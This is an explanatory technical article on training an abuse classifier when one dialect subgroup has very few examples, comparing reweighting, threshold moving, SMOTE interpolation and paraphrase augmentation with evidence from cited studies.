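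The benefit of discarding examples depends on the tails of the distribution. If all examples lie within a fixed distance of their mean, as in a uniform distribution, both classes soon include examples near the limit, and the boundary stays roughly central without any deletions. Chaudhuri and colleagues say discarding helps when the tails are heavy, but their theorems concern distributions such as the normal, whose tails are unbounded but light. The theorems also assume linear classifiers and perfectly separable training data. They show how discarding data can help, which standard learning theory did not explain, but they are of little use for predicting whether it will help on a particular set of comments.

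### Weighting a subgroup or equalising its labels

"Balancing" can mean two different operations. The company can give all 20 dialect comments the same extra weight, which makes the subgroup count for more but leaves a quarter of it abusive. Alternatively, it can give extra weight to only the 5 abusive dialect comments, until together they count as much as the 15 harmless ones. Giving all four cells (dialect or not, abusive or harmless) the same number of examples does both.

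Only equalising the labels changes the right answer for a dialect comment. Changing the mix of labels in the training data multiplies the predicted odds of a class by the ratio of its new odds to its old odds. Raising a class from 10% of the data to 50% changes its odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so the predicted odds are nine times too high. A case with a true risk of 10% then appears to have a risk of 50%, and a true risk of 2% appears as about 16%. In the dialect, going from 5 abusive and 15 non-abusive comments to equal numbers triples the odds of abuse, so a comment with a 25% chance of being abusive would score 50%.

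Weighting the subgroup as a whole doesn't change these odds if the model can tell the dialect from other comments. If it can't, its predictions for comments that might belong to either group shift towards the dialect's lower rate of abuse.

### The evidence on calibration

Medical researchers have studied this distortion most closely, because doctors act on predicted risks. Their studies balance outcomes rather than subgroups, so their results apply to equalising labels. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used logistic regression to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant. The training set had 518 malignant tumours among 2,695. By the rule above, balancing should raise the predicted log-odds by ln(2,177/518), or 1.44. The log-odds corrections needed to make the predictions right on average were between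 −1.32 and −1.50 after duplication, undersampling or SMOTE, and 0.06 without resampling. Resampling did not improve the ranking of patients either. The AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with a malignant tumour above a random patient without one, was 0.79 to 0.80 with and without resampling.

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to six algorithms and 18 simulated settings, with 2,000 datasets per setting. On average, no resampled model was better calibrated than the same algorithm trained on the original data. The resampled models again typically overestimated risk.

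The pattern also appears in real clinical data. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. The median change in AUC was −0.002 with duplication, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The median increase in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of participants had, duplication left the AUC of one model at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. Assigning everyone a risk of 4% would have given a score of about 0.038.

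The damage is much smaller in some tree-based models. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, averaged results for random forests and gradient boosting over five datasets, measuring calibration error as the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Training data | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
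| Duplication | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |

Memorisation may explain why duplication does so little harm to random forests. A fully grown tree can put a repeated example in its own leaf, where the copies hardly affect predictions for anyone else. In Andersen and colleagues' largest dataset, duplication raised a forest's Brier score only from 0.016 to 0.017, while undersampling raised it to 0.118. If so, the forest stayed well calibrated because the copies had little effect of any kind. Forests don't always stay well calibrated after duplication, since Carriero and colleagues found that one trained on duplicated intensive-care records overestimated risk.

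Undersampling did the most damage in Liu's rarest class, which had 34 positive examples among 2,417. Its calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set that remained, about 50 examples, because another random sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of losing data from the effect of changing the proportion of positives. Raising that proportion from 1.4% to 50% multiplies the odds of a positive by about 70, which alone could account for most of the error.

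The probabilities can be repaired afterwards. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance*, Piccininni and colleagues (2024) propose a correction computed from the change in class frequencies, which generally improved on the uncorrected models in simulations and in data from a stroke trial. The correction can also be learned from held-out data. This worked well in Liu's experiments but took 30% of the training examples, which for the company would be one or two abusive dialect comments. Carriero and colleagues found that a simple shift of the log-odds often failed to restore good calibration, because resampling had also made some predictions too extreme.

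### Moving the threshold instead

Many engineers resample because a classifier trained on rare events almost never predicts one. This happens because the usual cut-off is 50%, and a model that gives accurate probabilities will rarely put a rare event above that. Lowering the cut-off makes the model predict rare events more often without retraining it.

In the ovarian cancer study, the model trained on the original data detected 31% of malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of benign ones at a threshold of 0.5. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then lowered the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. This gave results similar to those of the resampled models at 0.5, which detected roughly 70 to 75% of malignant tumours and correctly classified about the same share of benign ones. The probabilities stayed accurate, so a hospital could choose another threshold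 later. A threshold of 0.1, for example, means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

Tuned thresholds also perform well against newer methods. Intharah and colleagues compared a tuned threshold with SMOTE, using random forests and gradient boosting. With both algorithms, the threshold scored higher by a median of about 0.04 on the geometric mean of the two classes' accuracies.

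The company could set a separate threshold for dialect comments. Equalising their abusive and harmless labels and using a threshold of 0.5 is roughly the same as leaving the labels alone and using 0.25. But a threshold cannot change how the model ranks comments, so if the model has learned a shortcut that ranks abusive dialect comments below harmless ones, no threshold will separate them. The company also can't tune the threshold reliably on its own data, because with 5 abusive comments the measured share it catches can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. It would do better to calculate the threshold from how harmful each kind of mistake is, which requires reliable probabilities for dialect comments.

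### When resampling does help

Resampling is useful when the mix of examples in the training data differs from the mix the model will be used on. If the company were about to open a regional site where half of the comments would be in the dialect, weighting the subgroup up to one half would match the training loss to that site's comments. Similarly, if abuse were much more common on the new site than in the training data, changing the label mix to match would improve calibration instead of harming it.

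Balancing can also help a model that cannot fit the data well. Intharah and colleagues cite a comparison by Elor and Averbuch-Elor in which balancing improved weak learners but not strong ones. The line between weak and strong learners is not sharp. In the simulations by Carriero and colleagues where only 2% of patients had the event, every form of resampling improved how well support vector machines and random forests ranked patients, but worsened the ranking by XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

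The best reason to undersample is that a shortcut ties the label to the subgroup, but enough examples must remain. Balancing the cells of Waterbirds leaves 224 photographs, which were enough for a network already trained to recognise objects on ImageNet, a large image collection. Balancing the four cells of comments would leave 20, five in each. Weighting keeps the other 9,980 comments and is easy to try, but if its effect depends on stopping training early, the company needs additional dialect comments to decide when to stop.

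## Interpolating between examples

Unlike duplication, SMOTE (the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) adds new points, placing each on the line between two real examples. It was introduced in 2002, and more than 34,000 works had cited it by November 2026, according to Intharah and colleagues. SMOTE works on lists of numbers, so the company would first have to convert its comments. The company could count features of each comment, such as particular words, or use an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a text.

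### The SMOTE rule

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2011), in *SMOTE*, an online edition of the original paper, give this procedure:

1. Take a minority example, x_i.
2. Find its five nearest neighbours among the other minority examples and choose one of them at random as x_j.
3. Draw a random number λ, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
4. Add the point x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with the minority's label.

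The comment "Shut thi gob, tha gormless lump" has 6 words, 4 of them dialect ("thi", "gob", "tha" and "gormless"), so two simple features would put it at (6, 4). Suppose its chosen neighbour has 4 words, 3 of them dialect, and λ is 0.4. The new point is

(6, 4) + 0.4 × (−2, −1) = (5.2, 3.6).

No comment has 5.2 words, but a classifier that takes two numbers as input will accept this point like any other.

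The pseudo-code in the same paper instead draws a separate random number for each feature, so the new point can fall anywhere in the rectangle that has the two comments at opposite corners, for example at (4.2, 3.9). Later descriptions, including that of Intharah and colleagues, use a single random number, which keeps the point on the line between the two comments.

Chawla and colleagues developed SMOTE, which adds points between existing examples, to stop classifiers from memorising. They argue that a decision tree trained on copies draws a tight box around each repeated example, while the points SMOTE adds lead it to draw larger boxes, which new examples are more likely to fall into. They tested this on mammogram data with 260 calcifications among 11,183 samples. Trees grown on many copies were much larger than trees grown with SMOTE and recognised fewer calcifications.

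Adding SMOTE to undersampling raised the AUC only slightly, by 0.001 to 0.008 across eight datasets, even with the best of several SMOTE settings. The dataset with the fewest minority examples, 41 oil slicks, gained the least, and four of the five SMOTE settings did worse on it than undersampling alone.

### Ten lines between five comments

The company's two classes are the same size, so the usual use of SMOTE, which adds examples to the smaller class, would add none. The company would have to apply it to the cell of 5 abusive dialect comments. The default setting would fail there because it requires five neighbours for each comment, and only four are available.

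The same problem has kept very small groups out of the benchmarks. Intharah and colleagues could not run SMOTE on four datasets whose training portions held five or fewer minority examples. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, dropped three datasets with fewer than eight such examples. The published averages are therefore weak evidence about cells as small as this one.

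With the number of neighbours lowered to four, any of the five comments can pair with any other, giving 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 lines. Adding 4,990 points to fill the cell to 4,995 would put about 499 on each line. All these points lie in a space of at most four dimensions, because each can be reached by starting at one comment and adding multiples of its differences from the other four. In an embedding of 768 numbers, that leaves at least 764 independent directions in which the new points do not vary. Similarly, if the comments are represented as word counts and none of the five contains "mardy", the count for "mardy" is zero in all 4,990 new points.

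Variants of SMOTE can improve little on this. Many of the 36 that Intharah and colleagues examined change which examples the method starts from, how many new points each example receives or which neighbour it is paired with. Borderline-SMOTE, for example, starts from minority examples that have many majority neighbours. With five comments, such choices only redistribute the new points among the same ten lines between them.

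Someone who saw only the new points could even work out the original five. Intharah and colleagues describe an attack by Ganev and colleagues that looks for places where at least three lines of synthetic records meet, as four do at each of the five comments. In their tests, the attack recovered 85% of the real minority records on average, with no false matches.

### Why the new points bunch together

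Interpolated points vary less than real examples. Let *x* and *y* be independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For a fixed λ, the point (1 − λ)*x* + λ*y* also has mean μ, and its variance is

((1 − λ)² + λ²)σ².

When λ is uniform between 0 and 1, λ² and (1 − λ)² each average 1/3, so the variance of the new points is ⅔σ².

Blagus and Lusa (2013) report the same two thirds for data with many features in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*. Their proof assumes that the two examples are independent. In their simulations, this was realistic in high dimensions but not in low ones, where an example's nearest neighbours tend to be very similar to it. With five comments and four neighbours, the assumption is safe in any number of dimensions, because SMOTE then picks the partner at random from all the other comments.

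Suppose the five comments have 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 words. Their mean is 6 and their variance is 8. The points SMOTE interpolates between pairs of different comments also average 6 words, but their variance is only about 4.7. A sample of five already tends to understate how much a dialect varies, and interpolation understates it further.

The bunching can mislead a classifier that relies on distances. If there are *d* features, each with variance σ², the squared distance between two independent real comments averages 2*d*σ², while that between a real comment and an interpolated one averages (1 + ⅔)*d*σ², a sixth less. Unless the two labels differ clearly in their average features, the nearest neighbours of a new comment with either label will tend to be synthetic. Blagus and Lusa warn that, after SMOTE, nearest-neighbour classifiers therefore assign most high-dimensional test examples to the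 minority class. They suggest selecting fewer features to reduce the problem.

### What lies between two texts

The midpoint of two embeddings may not be the embedding of any text. Many embedding models scale each embedding to length 1, so every text lies on the surface of a sphere. The midpoint of two different embeddings then lies inside the sphere. If they are at right angles, for example, their midpoint has a length of about 0.71. Rescaling it to length 1 would put it back on the surface, but there may be no text at that point either, because texts change by whole words, such as from "gob" to "trap", rather than continuously.

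Chawla and colleagues had a similar problem with a dataset about a can being crushed, where each example was a point on the can described by physical measurements. Interpolating between measurements could create points "under the surface" of the can, so they used less SMOTE on that dataset.

A classifier can still train on points that match no text, but their effect depends on the shape of its boundary. If two abusive comments lie on the abusive side of a flat boundary, every point between them does too, and none is closer to the boundary than the nearer comment. Interpolation therefore cannot move the maximum-margin boundary of a linear classifier, for the same reason that duplication can't. A curved boundary could pass between the two comments, and the new points then push the classifier to treat everything between them as abusive.

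A point interpolated between two minority examples may be mislabelled if, for instance, friendly banter lies between a threat and an insult. Intharah and colleagues describe a test for such errors from an earlier review by Hassanat's group. The reviewers hid some of the majority examples, oversampled the minority and found that the new points were often closest to hidden majority examples. However, all this evidence comes from one group, and the test is harsh when the majority is much larger, because even a real minority example may then have a majority example as its nearest neighbour.

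### Near-copies and missing extremes

More real examples would solve some of these problems but create another. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2026) studies SMOTE as the number of minority examples, *n*, grows while the number of neighbours, *K*, stays at the default of five. The distribution of the new points approaches the true distribution of the minority. But an example's five nearest neighbours also get closer as more examples fill the space, so each new point moves closer to the example it started from, and with large samples SMOTE produces near-copies.

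With *n* examples, *K* neighbours and *d* features, the typical distance between a new point and its starting example is about (*K*/*n*)^(1/*d*), relative to the size of the region that the minority occupies. For 5,000 examples and five neighbours, this is about 0.03 with two features, 0.5 with ten and 0.99 with 768. Near-copying is therefore mainly a concern for large tables with few columns. In the dialect cell, by contrast, new points can be far from the originals, and five comments are too few to show whether dialect speakers write anything similar to them.

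Sakho and colleagues also prove that SMOTE rarely produces points near the edge of the minority's region. Suppose the severity of abusive comments is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and SMOTE pairs comments at random, as it would with only five comments. A tenth of real comments score above 9, but fewer than 4% of the new points do, because a new point can score above 9 only if at least one of the two comments it was made from does, and even then it usually scores lower. So SMOTE under-represents the most severe abuse, which the company probably most wants to catch. The mildest abuse, which is hardest to tell from harmless comments, is equally rare among the new points.

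Using more neighbours makes the new points more varied but widens the thinly covered zone at the edge. Sakho and colleagues propose drawing new points from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to an example and its neighbours, so some can fall outside the region between the originals. By default, this method uses one more neighbour than there are features, so the dialect cell has enough examples for at most three features.

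### Measures that can disagree

Studies of SMOTE reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. G-mean, for example, is the geometric mean of the two classes' accuracies. It does not measure precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive.

Suppose a test set has 100 abusive comments and 9,900 harmless ones, and oversampling makes a classifier flag more of both.

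| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments caught | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 50 of 9,900 | 990 of 9,900 |
| G-mean | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Precision | 38% | 7% |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

G-mean rises because the classifier catches many more abusive comments while its accuracy on harmless ones falls by less than 10 percentage points. But harmless comments are so numerous that false alarms now greatly outnumber correct detections, which lowers precision and F1.

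G-mean and F1 depend on the threshold at which the classifier flags a comment. ROC-AUC (the AUC used in earlier sections) and PR-AUC depend only on how the classifier ranks comments. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where recall is the share of positives caught. It can be calculated by going down the ranking and averaging the precision at each positive.

AUC and PR-AUC can also disagree. For example, one ranking of 100 comments might put the only two abusive ones in places 1 and 41, while another puts them in places 20 and 22. Both rankings have an AUC of 0.80, but the PR-AUC is 0.52 for the first and 0.07 for the second, because PR-AUC weights a positive at the very top far more heavily. If moderators have time to read only the first few comments, PR-AUC is closer to what they need.

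### What the benchmarks found

*An empirical comparison and evaluation of minority oversampling techniques* (Kovács, 2019) is the largest published comparison of these methods, covering 85 oversamplers and 104 datasets. On average, SMOTE did better than no oversampling with all four types of classifier. Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested SMOTE and other oversamplers on 73 datasets and included newer classifiers, which build many small decision trees and add up their predictions. The table gives average AUC from both studies, with Kovács's figures as Intharah and colleagues report them.

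| Study | Classifier | No oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovács | Support vector machine | 0.857 | 0.900 |
| Kovács | Decision tree | 0.812 | 0.881 |
| Elor and Averbuch-Elor | Support vector machine | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Elor and Averbuch-Elor | Decision tree | 0.790 | 0.808 |
| Elor and Averbuch-Elor | LightGBM | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| Elor and Averbuch-Elor | XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| Elor and Averbuch-Elor | CatBoost | 0.889 | 0.887 |

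Elor and Averbuch-Elor concluded that only weak classifiers benefit from oversampling. CatBoost without oversampling had the highest average AUC of the classifiers they tested, and the small gain for XGBoost was within the variation between runs. However, they first listed LightGBM among the strong classifiers, then grouped it with the weak ones when it improved, which slightly weakens their conclusion.

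How each study chose its settings may explain much of why the gains differ in size. According to Elor and Averbuch-Elor, Kovács used the oversampler settings that scored best on the test data. When they did the same, SMOTE and its variants helped every classifier, but the gains for the strongest classifiers disappeared when they chose settings on separate validation data. An oversampler adds settings to try, and trying more settings makes it more likely that one will score well by luck.

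Intharah and colleagues ran their own benchmark with fixed settings, comparing SMOTE against no resampling on 106 datasets and six types of classifier. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the 636 comparisons by G-mean, 61.8% by F1, 49.7% by ROC-AUC and 34.3% by PR-AUC. This pattern suggests that SMOTE mostly made classifiers flag more cases without ranking them any better, which moving the threshold also does.

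SMOTE did worse with TabPFN-3.5, a recent pretrained model and a successor to the TabPFN-3 model described earlier. When Intharah and colleagues tested the model on 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered its ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032.

Newer variants have not clearly improved on SMOTE. In the papers that propose them, they beat SMOTE in 79% of comparisons, excluding ties. But Intharah and colleagues found that about half of the 71 studies they audited chose settings using the evaluation data. They also reran nine of the simpler variants with random forests and gradient boosting, and the median gap between each variant and SMOTE was at most 0.002 on both ranking measures. Kovács's results also show little difference between the top methods. The two highest-placed have average AUCs of 0.903 and 0.904 in smote-variants' *Ranking*, a summary published with the benchmark's software.

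The strongest evidence for SMOTE comes from datasets with very few minority examples. Sakho and colleagues tested random forests on 13 tabular datasets and found that training without rebalancing gave the best PR-AUC on 11. They then removed minority examples to increase the imbalance. In a version of the Haberman dataset with about 25 minority examples left, PR-AUC was 0.252 without rebalancing, 0.295 with duplication and 0.306 with SMOTE. In a version of the Phoneme dataset with about 39, the figures were 0.198, 0.200 and 0.224.

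These gains are uncertain because they come from a single random choice of which examples to keep, and from datasets that Sakho and colleagues selected because some form of rebalancing had helped. On California, another of the selected datasets, with about 100 minority examples, SMOTE lowered PR-AUC from 0.298 to 0.242. Still, the Haberman and Phoneme results are a reason not to dismiss interpolation for small groups based on averages over larger ones.

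### From rare classes to rare subgroups

Nearly all of this evidence concerns rare classes in tabular data. But the geometry applies to any small set of points, so a cell of five dialect comments has the same ten lines, reduced variance and missing extremes.

The benchmark scores are a weaker guide. Half of the datasets in the papers that Intharah and colleagues audited had nine or fewer features, while a text embedding has hundreds. On the five datasets they tested with at least 100 features, SMOTE won 24 of 30 comparisons by G-mean but only 9 by PR-AUC, similar to its results on the smaller datasets. These comparisons don't test whether a classifier has learned a shortcut that works for the larger groups and fails for the rare one. Interpolation may also reinforce coincidences. If all five abusive comments happened to be in capitals, every new point would share that feature.

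Some direct evidence on subgroups comes from medicine. Intharah and colleagues searched a medical database for studies that compared the disparities between groups when oversampling was and wasn't used, and found five. Four reported smaller disparities after oversampling and one reported mixed effects. They judged the studies from titles and abstracts, and regard the question as unsettled.

Worst-group accuracy has the same weakness as G-mean because it also depends on a threshold. If the company uses SMOTE to fill only the abusive dialect cell, the classifier will probably flag more dialect comments, both abusive and harmless. That could raise accuracy on the abusive comments from zero, and worst-group accuracy with it, even if the classifier is no better at telling the two apart. To test whether SMOTE improves this ability, the company could train one classifier with SMOTE and another with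 the cell's examples duplicated to the same size, then compare how well each ranks real dialect comments. Duplication changes the label mix in the same way, so a better ranking with SMOTE would suggest that interpolation helped.

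## Paraphrasing existing text

Unlike SMOTE, which can produce points that match no sentence, paraphrasing always produces text. The thesaurus, translation system or language model used may also add outside information. But these tools mostly rely on standard English, which affects how they reword text written in a dialect.

### Rewording one comment

In "Shut thi gob, tha gormless lump", "thi" means "your" and "tha" means "you". The simplest tools change single words. A well-known set of such edits is Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, applied to social media posts. It has four operations:

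- Synonym replacement looks a word up in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. "Lump" might become "clod", which is still an insult, or "swelling", which isn't. "Thi" and "tha" probably have no suitable entry and would stay as they are.
- Random insertion adds a related word at an arbitrary place, as in "Shut thi clod gob, tha gormless lump".
- Random swap exchanges two words. "Shut tha gob, thi gormless lump" means "Shut you gob, your gormless lump", which no speaker would write.
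- Random deletion removes a word, leaving perhaps "Shut thi gob, tha lump".

A pretrained language model can supply the words instead. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) placed gaps in a sentence and used BERT to fill them, changing about 30% of the text, or one or two words in this comment. Filling a gap before "gob" might produce "Shut thi big gob, tha gormless lump". If the gap replaced "gormless", BERT might fill it with "little", which is grammatical but makes the insult milder.

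Back-translation rewrites the whole sentence by translating it into another language and back. The comment might become "Halt die Klappe, du dummer Trottel" in German and then "Shut up, you stupid idiot" in English. The dialect is lost in the German version, which doesn't show that the writer used "tha" instead of "you". Back-translation can also return the same sentence repeatedly. About 80% of the back-translations that Cegin and colleagues collected were duplicates, which left two or three distinct versions of each original.

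A large language model can reword the comment in one step and change its structure more freely. It might produce "Close your mouth, you clueless oaf" if asked only for a paraphrase, or "Can tha not keep thi gob shut, tha gormless lump?" if also asked to keep the dialect.

### Five comments, five situations

All these methods change the wording, and some also change the grammar, but none changes the situation described. In every version, one person tells another to be quiet and calls them stupid, and a moderator would remove all of them for the same reason.

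Suppose the other four comments are a threat to a referee, a jibe about a neighbour's weight, a curse on a shopkeeper and a sneer at newcomers to the village. A hundred paraphrases would give the company 20 versions of each of the five comments. None would mock someone's disability, so the classifier would learn nothing about how dialect speakers do that.

If abuse in the dialect came in 20 equally common kinds, five random comments would cover about 4.5 of them on average, because some kinds would repeat. A hundred paraphrases of those comments would cover only the same kinds, while 100 new real comments would cover nearly all 20.

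Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from each household. For *n* original comments with *k* versions each, the usual formula is

effective sample size = *nk*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between versions of the same comment. It is 1 for exact copies and 0 for unrelated texts. If ρ is 0.8, five versions of each comment are worth 6.0 independent comments and 20 versions are worth 6.2. No number of versions can be worth more than 5/0.8, or 6.25. The formula is also generous to paraphrasing, since it assumes that dialect speakers could have written every version.

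Experiments also suggest that a few paraphrases of each text provide most of the benefit. When Cegin and colleagues updated all the parameters of two pretrained classifiers, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, they usually got the best accuracy with fewer than five new texts per original, far fewer than the 998 per original needed to fill the abusive dialect cell.

### When the rewrite loses the dialect

Paraphrasing can also move a comment out of its subgroup. Suppose the company adds 4,990 paraphrases of the abusive dialect comments and all of them come back in standard English. Its records now show a full cell, but the classifier sees only the texts:

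| Language of the text | Abusive | Not abusive | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Standard English | 9,985 | 4,985 | 67% |

Before the augmentation, half of the standard-English comments were abusive. The dialect has therefore become a stronger sign that a comment is harmless, which is the shortcut the company wanted to remove.

Language models tend to standardise what they rewrite. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when models were given personal stories with a general request to improve them, the new versions had fewer first-person pronouns, longer words and over four times as many dashes. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that classifiers were worse at identifying scientists' native languages from their English papers after a language model had rewritten the papers. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found a similar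 loss in classifiers that predict authors' personal traits, because rewriting had removed known markers of those traits. A prompt might still preserve a dialect, but someone who knows the dialect would have to check the results.

Changing the dialect can change the meaning too. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) includes ratings of translations from African American Language into mainstream English. For the sentence "Moms always buyin groceries like they preparing for a nuclear winter," GPT-4's version and a human's version both scored 2 for preserving the meaning, while a smaller model's scored 5. Either the task is hard or the ratings are unreliable.

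The company could instead rewrite standard-English comments into dialect, which would bring in new situations from the larger group. Researchers have done this with lists of grammatical rules. *Say It Another Way* (2025) gives a language model rules for African American English, such as dropping "are" ("They walking too fast") and using double negatives. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) applies nine such features to 35 short texts to test whether models annotate the same message differently in dialect.

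However, dialect text made by rule differs from text written by speakers. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a study that put reasoning problems into the dialect both by rule and by having speakers write them. Models lost considerably less accuracy on the rule-made versions. A classifier trained on rule-made dialect could therefore do well on similar text and still fail on real comments. A small regional dialect may also lack a reliable list of rules.

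### When the rewrite changes the label

"Ey up, tha daft apeth" is a friendly greeting in parts of northern England. A paraphrase such as "Hello, you stupid idiot" is abusive but would keep the label "harmless". The opposite error occurs if a model that avoids offensive language softens "Shut thi gob" to "Please stop talking" and the label stays "abusive". As with duplicated label errors, a fifth of the enlarged cell would be mislabelled if every paraphrase of one abusive comment lost the insult.

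*On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* (Piedboeuf and Langlais, 2024) gives an example from a dataset of ironic tweets. One tweet read "Work should be fun today", followed by an unamused face. GPT-3.5 paraphrased it to say that work today "is expected to be unenjoyable", which keeps the writer's meaning but loses the irony.

Manual checks on other tasks are more encouraging. Cegin and colleagues inspected a tenth of their augmented texts and found that all the paraphrases by a large language model kept their labels, as did 95 to 97% of the texts with inserted or replaced words. But their tasks were to identify the topic of a news story, the purpose of a request or the opinion in a review. A paraphrase can easily preserve these, but it can lose the difference between banter and abuse, which may depend on a single word.

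Wrong labels may also explain why augmentation can do harm when real data is plentiful. Okimura, Reid and colleagues (*On the Impact of Data Augmentation on Downstream Performance*, 2022) tested 12 methods on three sentence-classification tasks, mixing altered sentences with the originals. With a tenth of the training data, nine methods raised BERT's average F1, but none raised that of GPT-2, an early text-generating model. With all the data, no method helped either model. They suggest that the harm from mislabelled sentences then outweighs the benefit of extra variety, and that the models may already have learned from pretraining what the edits could teach them.

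### Do paraphrases beat copies?

Earlier studies often found that word edits and back-translation helped on small datasets. Piedboeuf and Langlais argue that these gains came mostly from the extra training steps that a larger training set gives a network. They therefore trained BERT for longer and tuned its settings before adding any new text. In one comparison on sorting questions by type, this alone raised the score from 79.4 in earlier work to 91.6.

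They then trained on sets of only about 10 or 20 real examples, with equal numbers from each class. The table gives average scores over five tasks and 15 runs. The scores are accuracy for two-class tasks and macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores, for the others.

| Added to the training set | 10 real examples | 20 real examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
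| EDA word edits | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Back-translations | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| New texts by GPT-3.5, written after seeing three examples | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| More real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Rewording existing examples did about as well as copying them, and neither did much better than adding nothing. New texts helped more, presumably because they described new situations, but real examples helped most.

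These experiments used several hundred labelled validation examples to decide when to stop training, and the company doesn't have those for its dialect. When Piedboeuf and Langlais trained without validation data, the average was 47.9 with nothing added, 49.6 with copies and 49.1 with word edits. Augmentation may therefore look useful to an engineer who can't tune the training, even though copying would work just as well.

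Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) seem to disagree. In their later study, *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, they concluded that paraphrasing and back-translation can match or beat newly generated text. They used GoEmotions, a large set of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. They enlarged the five rarest classes, which had from 75 examples (grief) to 291 (embarrassment), and fine-tuned two language models, LaBSE and DistilBERT. The table averages their results over the prompts and tools they tried, with the range in brackets.

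| Added to the five classes | F1 on those classes, LaBSE | F1 on those classes, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Copies (larger of two amounts) | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrases | 0.30 (0.26–0.39) | 0.26 (0.21–0.31) |
| Back-translations | 0.33 (0.29–0.38) | 0.33 (0.30–0.39) |
| New texts | 0.30 (0.24–0.33) | 0.28 (0.26–0.31) |

Copying did better than the average paraphrase with both models. The translation service DeepL gave the best back-translation result, although its output was the closest to the originals of any method tested. The study reports no repeated runs, and the F1 of LaBSE with GPT-3.5 paraphrases ranged from 0.28 to 0.39 depending on the prompt, so small differences between methods mean little.

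A difference in class balance helps reconcile the two studies. Piedboeuf and Langlais kept the classes balanced, so copies could not change how often the classifier predicted each class. In GoEmotions, the five classes were very rare, so adding any examples to them would make the classifier predict them more often. This probably explains most of the gain over adding nothing.

The number of real examples also differed. Seventy-five comments about grief already describe many situations, so paraphrases of them cover more situations and new texts add less. Piedboeuf and Langlais had between two and ten examples per class, which is closer to the company's five.

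New texts also have to resemble the real ones, whereas a paraphrase starts from something a person wrote. In the first study, new texts lowered accuracy on ironic tweets from 54.1% to 49.2% with ten real examples, and Piedboeuf and Langlais noticed that GPT-3.5 struggled with both irony and the style of Twitter.

Cegin and colleagues compared paraphrases by large language models with word insertions by BERT and found that paraphrasing had a larger advantage when examples were few. With 5 to 20 originals per label, and all of the classifier's parameters updated, paraphrasing raised accuracy by 2 to 11% relative to word insertion. With 30 or more originals, the advantage fell to between 0.5 and 4%. Most individual comparisons showed no significant difference, and the study did not test plain copying.

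Casula and Tonelli's study is closer to the company's problem because they measured hate speech detection separately for seven targeted groups. They started with 1,000 real posts and added about 30,000 copies or word-edited versions. Copying raised the F1 score for hateful posts in every group, by 0.01 to 0.09. Word edits raised it by 0.01 to 0.07 more than copying did, which seems to contradict the finding that word edits are no better than copies.

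However, half of the word-edited posts were hateful, while the copies apparently kept the original mix, in which about a quarter of posts were hateful. Some of the extra gain may therefore come from balancing the labels. Word edits also worked better than posts written by language models for every group except age, the rarest. For age, the difference (0.589 against 0.604) was small compared with the variation between runs.

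### Choosing which examples to rewrite

All these studies reword examples without asking where the classifier is failing. AIA² (Attribute-Agnostic Imbalance Augmentation), a method that Rao and colleagues published in August 2026, looks for those places first. It doesn't need to know who belongs to which subgroup. After one ordinary pass through the training data, it repeats the following steps between passes:

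1. It finds slices, groups of texts that have similar content and receive similar predictions. To do this, it joins each text's embedding to the classifier's predicted probabilities, links the text to its 15 nearest neighbours, and divides the resulting network into clusters.
2. It measures each slice's label deficits, meaning how far each label's share in the slice falls short of its share in the whole dataset. If half of all comments are abusive but only 25 of the 100 in a slice are, the deficit for "abusive" is 0.25.
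3. It selects seed examples with the missing label, starting with those on which the classifier has the highest loss.
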